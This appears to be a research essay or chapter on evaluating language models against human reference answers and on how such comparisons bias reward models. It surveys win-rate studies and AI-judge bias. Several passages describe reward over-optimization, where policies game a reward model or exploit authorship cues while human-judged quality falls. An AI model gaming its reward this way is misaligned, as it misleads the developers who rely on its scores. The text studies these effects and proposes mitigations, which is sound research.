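Removing the label from an answer doesn't always hide who wrote it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but didn't change the style of the answers, and they warn that experts may have recognized OpenAI's models by their em dashes and Claude by its first-person phrasing. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. How well judges spot such signs depends on their experience. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to identify AI-written articles. People who seldom or never used language models for writing did little better than chance. The majority vote of five people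 who often did was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been reworded to avoid detection.

However, it is hard to separate judges' recognition of AI text from their view of its quality. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained writers were less likely to choose excerpts that detection software rated as more obviously AI-written. Stylistic features, especially cliché density, accounted for about 16% of that effect, and readers can dislike clichés regardless of who wrote them. Readers' preferences can also influence their guesses about who wrote a text. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* found that participants usually considered the AI text more readable but assumed that the more readable text was the human one. So a link between judges' guesses and their choices doesn't prove that the guesses caused the choices.

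### Catching an over-optimized policy

Win rates against references can also show when training has gone too far. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies, each with a different penalty for moving away from the supervised model, against an earlier version of their reward model. For each policy, they compared the reward model's predicted win rate against the references with the win rate from labelers' judgments. They plotted both against the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model, which is the average of the log-ratio in the penalty term and measures how far the policy has moved.

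Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization against the reward model. With further optimization, the predicted win rate kept rising while the win rate measured from labelers' choices fell, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. The most heavily optimized policy had a KL divergence of about 250, compared with 18 and 14 respectively for the final 1.3B and 6.7B policies, which were trained on a later reward model.

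The reward model's scores couldn't have revealed the decline in quality, because the policy was being trained to raise them. Detecting it required new human judgments. Comparing every policy with the same human-written references put all the policies on one curve. Comparing each policy only with the next would have shown where quality began to fall, but not directly when a policy had become worse than the references.

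No fixed KL limit can replace this check. Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence of $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is only 5.2 when picking the best of 512 summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, best-of-N and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality, even though the reinforcement-learning policy had moved farther from the supervised model.

Measuring how closely a summary resembles the reference is also not enough. Scores from ROUGE, a standard metric based on shared words and phrases, matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time on pairs from the feedback model, which is no better than guessing. When the team used ROUGE to pick the best of N summaries, the win rate against the references peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level than when they used a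 reward model.

A developer who chooses the policy with the highest measured win rate should test it again on new comparisons. The highest of several noisy win rates is likely to be partly due to luck, so the second measurement gives a fairer estimate of how often the policy beats its human references.

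## Where models have passed human references

Models first overtook the cheapest human references, which were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues' smaller model trained on human feedback beat these summaries 61% of the time. Developers have since compared models with paid contractors, physicians, trained fiction writers and professionals with long careers. Models caught up with some of these people quickly and with others only in late 2025. On one collection of freelance projects, they had barely started to win by February 2026.

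### Early results

*WebGPT* compared model answers with two kinds of human reference, using questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors wrote one kind with the same text-based web browser as the model, and the other was the forum's top-voted answer. Judges preferred the best model's answer to the contractors' 56% of the time and to the top-voted answer 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the citations from the model's answers because they would have shown which answer was the model's.

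For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic hired freelance writers to write the replies an ideal assistant would give. Crowd workers preferred the Anthropic model's replies to the writers' slightly more than half the time.

These narrow wins over contractors and freelancers probably overstate how good the models' answers are. The judges came from the same workforce whose comparisons had trained the model, so it had been trained extensively to produce answers they would prefer, while the human writers had no such training.

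In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced, prematurely, that their translation system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators judge the same material again. The translators had no clear preference for the human version when they judged accuracy one sentence at a time, but they preferred it when they saw whole articles. Some mistakes, such as translating a name in two different ways, only show up across sentences.

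### Office work

*GDPval* sets a harder standard, because its references come from people doing the kind of work they do for a living. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the designers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector they picked the digital occupations with the highest total wages, for a total of 44, including lawyers, registered nurses, concierges and private detectives. The experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation, and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

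In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must use a list of steps and a file of screenshots to make an illustrated guide to managing reservations. The expert who wrote the task also made the reference, a finished PDF. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare it with the model's version without being told which is which.

In the first round, in September 2025, the experts' work won 52.4% of its comparisons with the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, so the experts were ahead however one counts the ties, if only just. (The first version of the paper describes the model's 47.6% as just over half the tasks, which Patwardhan and colleagues later corrected to just under half.)

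The table follows the score through later announcements. The last column is the share of comparisons that the expert's work won.

| Date | Model | Model won or tied | Expert won |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 25.9% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
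| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% |

By OpenAI's figures, models passed the experts between late September and December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60.0% of its comparisons and tied 14.1%. Patwardhan and colleagues presented an update at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, in which the top model reached roughly 74% and several models were above 50%.

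Better models may not account for the whole jump. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 Thinking had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 Thinking lacked. Access to better spreadsheet software, for example, will help a model produce better spreadsheets.

OpenAI credited GPT-5.2's 70.9% to expert human judges, but its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% without identifying the graders. OpenAI has an automated grader that agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with each other 71% of the time. In September 2025 the company said it didn't use this grader in place of experts because it was less reliable. The graders for GPT-5.5 in April were therefore probably human, but the December scores for GPT-5.2 are safer to cite as human judgments.

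If the April figure is right, GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts. The announcement doesn't separate wins from ties, but the model lost only 15.1% of its comparisons, so it would be level with the experts only if about 70% were ties. That is more than three times GPT-5.2 Thinking's share of ties.

The order of the leading models is less certain. GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than the score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 in March, but the margin of error on GPT-5.5's score is about 2.9 points if OpenAI kept the original design and judgments of the same task again have a correlation of 0.3. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells as the more accurate version, scored 82.3%, below the ordinary GPT-5.5.

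OpenAI then changed what it reported. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed scores from GDPval-AA, a version that ranks models against one another and whose scores can't be placed on the scale above. In September, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) noted that the launch materials omitted GDPval.

### Where the office experts held on

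In the first round, the models did worst on plain text. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) took the following win rates from one of the paper's charts:

| Format of the work | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel | 45% | – |
| PDF | 46% | – |
| PowerPoint | 48% | – |

This seems odd, since language models produce text most naturally. Differences between the tasks may partly explain it, as Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks involve different occupations and kinds of work from the others. Claude may also have won over graders with layout, which they singled out as its strength and which matters little in an email.

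More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. A prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them eliminated the squares and cut the share of PowerPoint files with such errors to 64%. Some of the experts' lead over GPT-5 in September 2025 therefore came from formatting errors that the model could avoid when prompted to check its files. The black squares must also have been a good clue that a file came from a model, whatever the graders had been told.

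Models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The strongest models nearly matched experts in government, retail and wholesale work, while in some other sectors every model did badly. More reasoning raised GPT-5's score by at most 6.1 points and that of o3, an older OpenAI model, by at most 4.3.

### What self-contained tasks leave out

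Each GDPval task includes everything needed to do it. The model gets one attempt and never has to ask the client for clarification. The test excludes work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on tests like this would show that professionals can delegate more of their tasks, but not that AI can do their jobs from end to end. They compare the likely effect to that of coding agents on programmers, who now spend more of their time planning and checking.

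Brand and Burnham also found that keeping human references fixed gives newer models an unfair advantage on some tasks. More than half of the GDPval tasks involve research, and models can search the web. About 5% of the tasks are written from a point in time that has since passed. One asks for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model tested in 2026 can look up what happened, while the expert had to guess. Because only about 5% of tasks are affected, this advantage can add at most about five points to the score, which can't explain a rise from 48% to 85%.

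They were less sure how the graders made their choices. A grader might go by how a report looks, even though a paying client would care whether its figures are right. Graders typically spent an hour or more on a comparison, which suggests that most of them did more than glance at the formatting.

Even a high win rate saves less time than one might expect, because somebody still has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much faster an expert would be who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task alone if it isn't good enough:

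$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{H}{M+R+(1-w)H}$$

Here $H$ is the time the expert needs for the task (404 minutes on average), $M$ the time the model takes, $R$ the time for the review (109 minutes) and $w$ the model's win rate. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than an expert, but with a win rate of 39% the speed-up was only 1.12. If nothing else changed, a win rate of 84.9% would raise the speed-up to about 2.3, and a win rate of 100% would raise it only to 3.6.

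The estimate is crude and could be too high or too low. It assumes that the expert gets nothing useful from a failed attempt, and it leaves out the consequences of a serious mistake that the review misses. But it helps explain how a model can beat experts in most comparisons and still leave them with plenty of work.

### Freelance projects

Expert work still won by a huge margin in another test at about the same time. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. The references are the files the freelancers delivered. Each freelancer had worked at least 2,000 hours and earned at least $23,000 on Upwork. Clients had paid an average of $600 per project, and the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each.

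In the original study, three evaluators judged from a reasonable client's point of view whether the AI system's work was at least as good as the freelancer's. Brand and Burnham report that, as of February 2026, the best system met this standard on 4% of projects. The top score on GDPval that month was 74%. Both scores count a tie as a success.

The projects call for skills that writing an office memo doesn't. In one, a freelancer spent 60 hours building a 3D model of a set of earbuds from photographs and making five animations of its features. Another freelancer spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a specified set of instruments. Projects like these have many small details to get right, and a client can see or hear most of the mistakes.

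Some of the gap came from the software rather than the models. One of the test setups ran on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't work, so models had to use weaker substitutes. In another, models relied on a separate video generator that had trouble rendering text. The first evaluations also had a one-hour limit. The organizers later extended the limit considerably and installed more software, and Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

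Claude Opus 4.6 held the top score in February. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so 4% may not be the current level. But models were still far behind these freelancers two months after passing the office professionals.

### Medical answers

In medicine, the most informative experiment let physicians see the models' answers. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on a test of how well models reply to conversations about health. They asked physicians to write the best reply they could. Some wrote from scratch, and others started from existing models' replies, which they could improve.

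Physicians who started from replies by September 2024 models improved them, but on average those given replies by April 2025 models did not. Physicians who wrote without any model's help scored lower than the models.

Whereas GDPval used blind comparisons, here physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, such as a warning sign that the reply should mention, and a language model checked which criteria a reply met. A long reply has more chances to meet them. Writing chatbot replies also isn't part of a physician's normal work, so the low scores for unaided physicians are weak evidence of how they would treat a patient. The results for edited replies are harder to dismiss, because those physicians started with a complete draft and only had to find something to fix.

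OpenAI has since moved to a newer test, HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5% on it in July 2026, compared with 49.5% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI listed no physician score alongside these, so they don't show how either model compares with a doctor.

### Fiction

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of fiction, models passed the human references only after fine-tuning. Expert readers, who didn't know which excerpts were human, strongly preferred those by trained writers to those that models wrote from a prompt alone. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's excerpts, by a wide margin for faithfulness to the author's style and a narrower one for writing quality.

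Both rounds used the same kind of task, human writers and expert readers. A test that used only a prompt would have shown trained writers still comfortably ahead. That would have been correct for anyone using an ordinary chatbot in 2025, but it would have understated what the technology could do. The excerpts were also short, so the study didn't test the different task of holding a reader's interest for 300 pages.

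### The task and the writer

These results can give a rough idea of whether the task or the human writer has more effect on when models surpass human references. *WebGPT* comes closest to testing the writer's effect, because it compared the same model's answers to the same kind of question with two kinds of reference. The model won 56% of the time against contractors' answers and 69% against top-voted Reddit answers, a difference of 0.56 in log-odds. If a single scale fits both comparisons, the contractors' answers would beat the Reddit answers about 64% of the time. The true difference could be larger or smaller, since the two comparisons used different judges and only one included citations.

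Research on news summaries supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that a good language model's summaries were about as good as those of their freelance writers. Models at the time could easily beat the highlights scraped from news sites, so a developer's choice of reference would have determined whether the model appeared to clearly beat humans or only match them.

Differences between tasks look bigger. Claude Opus 4.1's win rates were 48% on PowerPoint files and 14% on plain text, a gap of 1.7 in log-odds, and all the references came from experienced professionals recruited in the same way. The top scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in February 2026 are 4.2 apart in log-odds. The two tests used different models, software and judges, and the Remote Labor Index's freelancers may have been better or worse at their work than GDPval's office experts. But the difference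 between these two groups of experienced professionals would have to be implausibly large to explain most of the gap.

Researchers could use GDPval to separate the two effects fairly cheaply. Each of its 220 public tasks has one expert's answer, and a second set of answers from people of a different skill level would show how much the win rate depends on who wrote the reference. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of an expert's time at $361 per task, which comes to about $79,000 for all 220, excluding recruitment and grading.

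## How references bias reward models

Every comparison with a reference also trains the reward model and can bias it. The model learns to predict which answer labelers chose, and it can use anything in the text that helps. If the human answer usually loses, signs of human authorship help, even if they have nothing to do with why it lost. These signs might be a missing capital letter or a clipped phrase in a Reddit summary, or the absence of bold headings in an office memo. A reward model that relies on these source cues will give a good answer a lower score because it resembles the human answers that usually lost.

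### A bonus for human authorship

Suppose the reward model's score is its estimate of quality, $q$, plus a bonus $b$ for human authorship:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+b\,h(y)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a human-written answer and 0 for a model's. The predicted chance that a reference beats a model's answer is then

$$\sigma\big(q_{\text{ref}}-q_{\text{model}}+b\big)$$

Take the extreme case of a reward model that can't judge quality at all and sees only who wrote each answer. If references win 30% of their comparisons, its average loss on them is

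$$-0.3\log\sigma(b)-0.7\log\sigma(-b)$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(b)=0.3$, which gives $b=\log(0.3/0.7)=-0.85$.

This reward model doesn't measure writing quality, yet it agrees with the labelers on 70% of these comparisons. Labelers in the 2020 project agreed with one another 72% of the time, so an accuracy score wouldn't reveal the problem.

Suppose a reward model has the same $b$ but otherwise judges quality perfectly. A human answer with a true lead of 0.5 should beat the model-written answer 62% of the time. The reward model instead scores it 0.35 lower than the model-written answer, predicts a 41% chance that it wins, and ranks it second. An excellent human answer with a true lead of 2 still ranks first, but its predicted chance of winning falls from 88% to 76%.

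Real reward models fall between these two cases. They can detect some of what makes an answer good, and $b$ captures the average of what they miss. The resulting penalty may be about right for the typical reference in the training data, but it will be wrong for an unusually good one and for other kinds of human writers. For example, a reward model that learned $b$ from hurried Reddit users would apply the same penalty to a paid professional who writes in a similar style.

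The labelers were right to mark down the CNN/DailyMail highlights for leaving out key points, so a negative $b$ doesn't mean that they were biased. The reward model goes wrong if it learns to penalize text that looks like a highlight instead of text that leaves out key points, because it then penalizes complete highlights too.

### Weak and strong opponents

The value of $b$ depends on which policies the references faced. The table applies the authorship-only formula to the win rates that Stiennon and colleagues measured, plus an invented stronger model:

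| Opponent | References win | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Large supervised model | 57% | +0.28 |
| 1.3B feedback model | 39% | −0.45 |
| 6.7B feedback model | about 30% | −0.85 |
| Invented stronger model | 5% | −2.94 |

The references are the same kind of text in every row. Against weak baselines, human authorship predicts a win and the bonus is positive. Against strong policies it predicts a loss. A reward model trained on all the labels so far learns a blend of these values, which may be wrong for every one of the opponents. About three quarters of the comparisons with references in the 2020 project were against plain supervised baselines, so its blend was probably positive. (Losses that always count the human answer as the winner also push $b$ upward.)

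The bias can affect reinforcement learning because the reward model responds to cues associated with authorship, and the policy can produce those cues. A bonus for authorship itself would cancel, since all the policy's answers are machine-written. If $b$ is positive, the policy can earn reward by imitating human habits, possibly including spelling mistakes. If $b$ is negative, it can earn reward by exaggerating whatever marks its own prose. When developers then compare the new policy with the same references, its answers are easier to tell apart from them, which makes the cue easier to learn.

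On-policy pairs limit this bias. If one of two samples from the same policy uses a bulleted list and the other doesn't, the label gives some evidence about whether people like lists, with authorship held constant. This only works for features that the policy varies. If the policy never misspells anything, misspellings appear in the reward model's training data only in references, alongside the other traits of human writing.

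A biased $b$ also distorts the reference-based zero. With $b=-0.85$, a policy's answer that is exactly as good as its reference is predicted to beat it 70% of the time. This predicted win rate is too high, and a reward that passes the answer's lead over the reference through a sigmoid flattens too early.

### The 2020 probes

Stiennon and colleagues tested what their reward models had learned by scoring pairs built for that purpose. The models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the tests are easy to repeat on a newer reward model.

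In one test, labelers improved summaries that were either references or outputs of a supervised model. Other people and the reward models then compared each original with its improved version. When the improved version was longer, the 6.7B reward model preferred it 89.2% of the time and people preferred it 88.6% of the time, so the reward model could evidently recognize improvements. It did worse than people only when the improved version was shorter, which is the length bias described earlier.

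Labelers and the reward model both favored longer summaries, but the reward model did so more often. When two summaries sampled from the 6.7B supervised model were compared, labelers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time, and the 6.7B reward model scored it higher 60.3% of the time. Authorship can't explain this, because both summaries came from the same model. But models trained with human feedback wrote longer summaries than Reddit users did, so in a comparison with a reference, length also hinted at which summary was the model's, and favoring length favored the model.

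The researchers also compared references with sentences copied from the post. These extracts did poorly with labelers on Reddit posts. In one example, a 20-year-old woman has forgotten to give her boss her schedule from another job. Her own TL;DR got an overall score of 6 out of 7, and the first two sentences of her post, which give her age, her boss's age and the fact that she has two jobs, got 3. Here is how often each reward model preferred the reference:

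| Reference compared with | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| First two sentences | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| First three sentences | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Three random sentences | 69.5% | 59.5% |

The larger reward model's preference for the reference fell by 17 points when the extract gained a third sentence. That sentence presumably adds some information, which could explain the drop, but so could a bias toward length. The table can't show whether reward models favor human writing, because the same Reddit user wrote both the TL;DR and the copied sentences.

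The clearest example of a misleading cue is a question at the end of a reference. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the references for posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. It had probably learned to reward a closing question because most of the training posts were about relationships, where many people do want advice. The 6.7B model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, but it did worse than the 1.3B model on the three-sentence extracts.

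### When the answer key is human

A benchmark can also reward source cues. RewardBench gives the reward model a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt and counts how often it scores the chosen one higher. In the mathematics subset, a human wrote the chosen solution, and the rejected one is a language model's faulty attempt. A reward model with a large positive $b$ would therefore do well without checking the steps, while one with a large negative $b$ would do badly even if it were good at mathematics.

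Kim and colleagues (2024) criticized this design in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* and introduced an alternative, RewardMATH. They noted that solution length also separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones. The boxed final answers that the HelpSteer3-Preference team noticed were another shortcut. A high score on this subset is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can follow a proof.

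The successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), avoids most of this. Each of its mathematics questions has one correct solution and three incorrect ones, all from language models, and the researchers checked every item by hand. For questions with a precise instruction, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence, all four answers come from the same model. Otherwise a reward model might have to choose between a good answer that ignores the instruction and a poor one that follows it.

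Matching the source of the answers matters less for some tasks. On questions of fact, Malik and colleagues compared sets of four answers from one model with sets that mixed answers from several. Neither was clearly harder for reward models, and their scores on the different versions correlated at more than 0.85. But reward models found it easier to reject answers from a model told to insert mistakes than answers with natural mistakes. Deliberate errors may be more obvious, or they may have some other feature that reward models can detect.

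Malik and colleagues also found a bias that may exist before a reward model is trained on any preference data, since developers usually build reward models from existing language models. The team scored answers from eight models to 977 prompts, using reward models built on the Tulu, Llama and Qwen families. Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable, so the team converted each reward model's scores into ranks. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own family slightly higher than other reward models ranked the same answers. Because the comparison is between reward models, differences in answer quality cancel out.

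Training data had a separate effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu team's preference data, which includes Tulu's own answers, favored Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on another dataset did. But the bias toward the base model remained when the researchers looked at each dataset separately.

The tests covered only machine-written answers, so they don't show that reward models are biased against human ones. They do suggest that removing the references from the training data may not bring $b$ to zero. Building the reward model from an unrelated model family isn't a safe way to avoid the bias either. In the same paper, policies built on Tulu averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on nine tasks after training against sound reward models from their own lineage. With reward models built on Llama's instruction-tuned version, they averaged only 54.5 to 56.4, compared with 54.1 before training.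 Those reward models had nevertheless scored higher on the benchmark.

### The taste for machine-written text

Most of the evidence that language models score human writing lower comes from prompted judges, which are general-purpose models asked to choose between two texts. These findings don't automatically apply to reward models. A developer can change a reward model's preferences by changing the labels it is trained on, whereas a prompted judge already has its preferences before it is asked to choose. Still, both start from a pretrained language model and could share some of its preferences.

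The main experiment is by Laurito and colleagues (2025), who named the effect AI–AI bias. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, along with abstracts of 100 papers and summaries of 250 films. Five language models each wrote their own version, and the same five then chose between the human text and each machine text, seeing every pair in both orders. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the published data. For the product descriptions, they were:

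| Machine text by | Five models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77–95% of the time | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55–76% of the time | 29% |

People's choices imply a $b$ of +0.58 for the human descriptions against GPT-4's, while the models' choices imply values between −1.2 and −2.9 for the same texts. If GPT-4's descriptions had been better in a way that people care about, people should have chosen them too. A judge that stands in for human labelers is supposed to predict what humans choose, and these models did that badly, even if one can argue that their judgment was better.

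Żatuchin's new question was whether each model also favored its own writing. Some models write more appealing text than others, and some judges favor machine text more than others, so Żatuchin first removed both effects. Żatuchin then compared the five cases in each dataset where a model judged its own text with the twenty where it judged another model's. Across the three datasets, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting an advantage of 5 points, but could have missed one of about 3 points.

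So these models seem to be biased toward machine-written text in general, rather than each toward its own. Anyone who uses a judge to compare human and machine answers therefore can't remove the bias by picking a judge from another company.

Individual results are noisier than they look. Each pair was shown in both orders, and in the runs that recorded position, the judge chose the first text both times or the second text both times on a median of 40% of the items. Using both orders stops this position bias from favoring either author, but the bias still pulls the results toward 50%, so the models' underlying preference for machine text may be stronger than measured. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, a competing interest that the paper discloses.

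Some of judges' apparent favoritism toward their own answers is deserved. Among the studies that Żatuchin reviews, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong judges mostly preferred their own answers on checkable tasks because those answers were correct. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting both answers in one style reduced judges' preference for their own by a third to a half, so style accounts for a good part of the preference but not all of it.

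### The referee reports

In October 2026, the Harvard study *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared experts' reviews of unpublished papers with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8. The result was almost as lopsided against the human references as it could be. The 134 human reviews were much better references than a Reddit user's TL;DR. They came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays reviewers well and asks for detailed, constructive advice. Of the 74 paper authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high.

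The main judge was GPT-5.5. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), it preferred Claude's review in 132 pairs and the human's in none. In the other two pairs, its choice changed when the order did. (One of the paper's figures appears to show 134 out of 134.)

King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company so that it wouldn't be related to the writer. If Żatuchin is right about a shared taste, that precaution doesn't help much. But they knew about AI–AI bias, so they also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style as a test, checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and asked human editors to judge some of the pairs.

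The check of the reviews' claims is the best evidence that the difference in quality is real, because a preference for machine prose wouldn't by itself make the human reviewers' claims wrong. EconoTimes reports that the check found 152 errors in 956 assessments of the human reviews' claims (16%) and 57 in 1,039 assessments of the AI reviews' claims (5%).

The editors' verdicts support the same conclusion but are easier to question. Three former journal editors each judged ten unlabeled pairs of reviews and preferred the AI's review in 26 of the 30. They hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a review was clear and thorough but not whether its criticisms were right. With only 30 judgments, the true rate could be from about 70% to 95%, and the range is wider still because only three people made them.

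Erz (2026) relays other objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. Most of the papers were quantitative, the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects, and a language model wrote the criteria on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews. The last objection is serious for the scores on individual criteria but matters less for the overall ranking, which GPT-5.5 made from the reviews alone. The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest, since they helped create and run rapidPeer, but they say the findings don't favor it.

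The evidence suggests that Claude's reviews really were better, at least on accuracy. AI–AI bias could help explain why GPT-5.5 was unanimous when the editors weren't, but ordinary inconsistency among the editors could too.

These verdicts would still be dangerous training data for a reward model, even if every one were correct. If references win none of 132 comparisons, no finite $b$ minimizes the loss, so the reward model can keep improving its predictions by penalizing human-looking text more and more heavily. The editors' choices, by contrast, would give a $b$ of −1.9. The verdicts include no case in which a human review deserved to win, so the reward model can't learn from them to recognize one.

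### Rewriting an answer without changing its content

The most direct test for source cues is to change an answer's style without changing its content. A developer can have a language model rewrite the reference in the policy's style, then score both versions with the reward model. If the score rises sharply, this suggests the reward model was responding to style, though the rewrite may also have fixed a mistake or clarified a confusing sentence, which would justify a higher score.

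Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite each answer twice, so any general polish it adds should be in both versions being compared. The model first exaggerated one feature of the answer, such as jargon, then rewrote the result without the exaggeration. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three language models prompted to act as judges.

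Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. For lists and similar structure, they disagreed on only about 15%, since people liked structure too. The prompted judges preferred the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The researchers traced some of this to the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, labelers preferred the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. By the formula for $b$, jargon alone would earn a bonus of just 0.18, which seems too small to explain the reward models' strong preference for it. Perhaps jargon tends to occur with other things labelers liked, or perhaps the reward models inherited the preference from their base models.

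To reduce this bias, the team added training pairs in which the exaggerated version loses. This usefully lowered the reward models' average disagreement with people, though only from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also roughly halved their excess preference for the exaggerated answers, and they did about as well as before on RewardBench.

All of those answers were machine-written. King and Worthington rewrote human text in different styles, but they did so to test a prompted judge rather than a reward model. The closest test of a reward model on human references is still the set of edited summaries from 2020, and those edits deliberately changed the summaries' quality.

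### Matching, adjusting and leaving out

Developers can also pair a reference only with model answers of similar length and formatting. The length filter on the TL;DRs was a mild version of this, but Stiennon and colleagues' reward models still favored longer summaries. Strict matching discards many pairs, and if the policy nearly always writes at the upper length limit, the remaining references will be atypical. Matching also can't remove cues that developers didn't think to match.

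A source covariate keeps all the pairs. The developer tells the reward model during training who wrote each answer, and fits

$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma\big(q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2)+b\,[h(y_1)-h(y_2)]\big)$$

After training, the developer discards $b$ and uses $q$ as the reward. In an on-policy pair the term in brackets is zero, so those pairs train only $q$. Because $b$ changes with the opponent, a separate constant for each policy would be better than a single shared one.

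This has two problems. The network can often infer authorship from the text, so $q$ may still include part of the authorship effect. The covariate also absorbs real differences, not only spurious ones. If the references are worse on average, discarding $b$ makes them look as good as the policy's answers, and the reward model's predicted win rates and reference-based zero lose their meaning. Stiennon and colleagues used source and length as covariates with human references, but only to analyze labelers' choices afterward, not to train a reward model.

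The simplest remedy is to leave comparisons with references out of the reward model's training. The labelers' choices in those comparisons can still be used to detect drift and measure win rates. However, the reward model then has to extrapolate when it scores human answers, and it never learns from cases where a person wrote something better than the policy could. Many projects already leave references out. InstructGPT apparently did, and so did HelpSteer3-Preference. But neither compared reward models trained with and without references, so how much bias this removes is unknown.

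A developer can run the calibration check described earlier on comparisons left out of training, one opponent at a time. Suppose the reward model predicts that references will beat an old baseline 40% of the time, but labelers choose them 57% of the time. The difference, 0.69 in log-odds, is a rough estimate of how much the reward model undervalues the references in that pairing. This method doesn't require rewriting any answers, but it can't show which cue is responsible.

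Whatever the remedy, a developer should check the policy as well as the reward model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can increase another. They trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length, and its answers became shorter but also overconfident. The model got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed, so the penalty had caused both effects.

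Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases. None came with enough evidence to show that the bias had gone away instead of moving to another feature. A test on a fixed set of answers can't show this, because the policy goes on to write answers outside the set. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different starting models against the corrected reward model, then measuring how length, confidence and flattery have changed. A developer who has just removed length as a source cue should also measure the other ways the policy's answers differ from the references, such as formatting, spelling and tone.

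## Training that assumes the human answer wins

A developer who has a human answer to every prompt can produce preference data almost for free. The developer pairs each human answer with one from the policy, and a script marks the human answer as preferred without anyone reading either. The accuracy of these labels depends on the quality of the references. In the 2020 project, automatic labels would have contradicted labelers on 43% of comparisons between the references and the large supervised model, and on 61% of those with the 1.3B feedback model. Labelers' mistakes partly cancel out, but every wrong automatic label favors the human answer.

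### Demonstrations in Atari games

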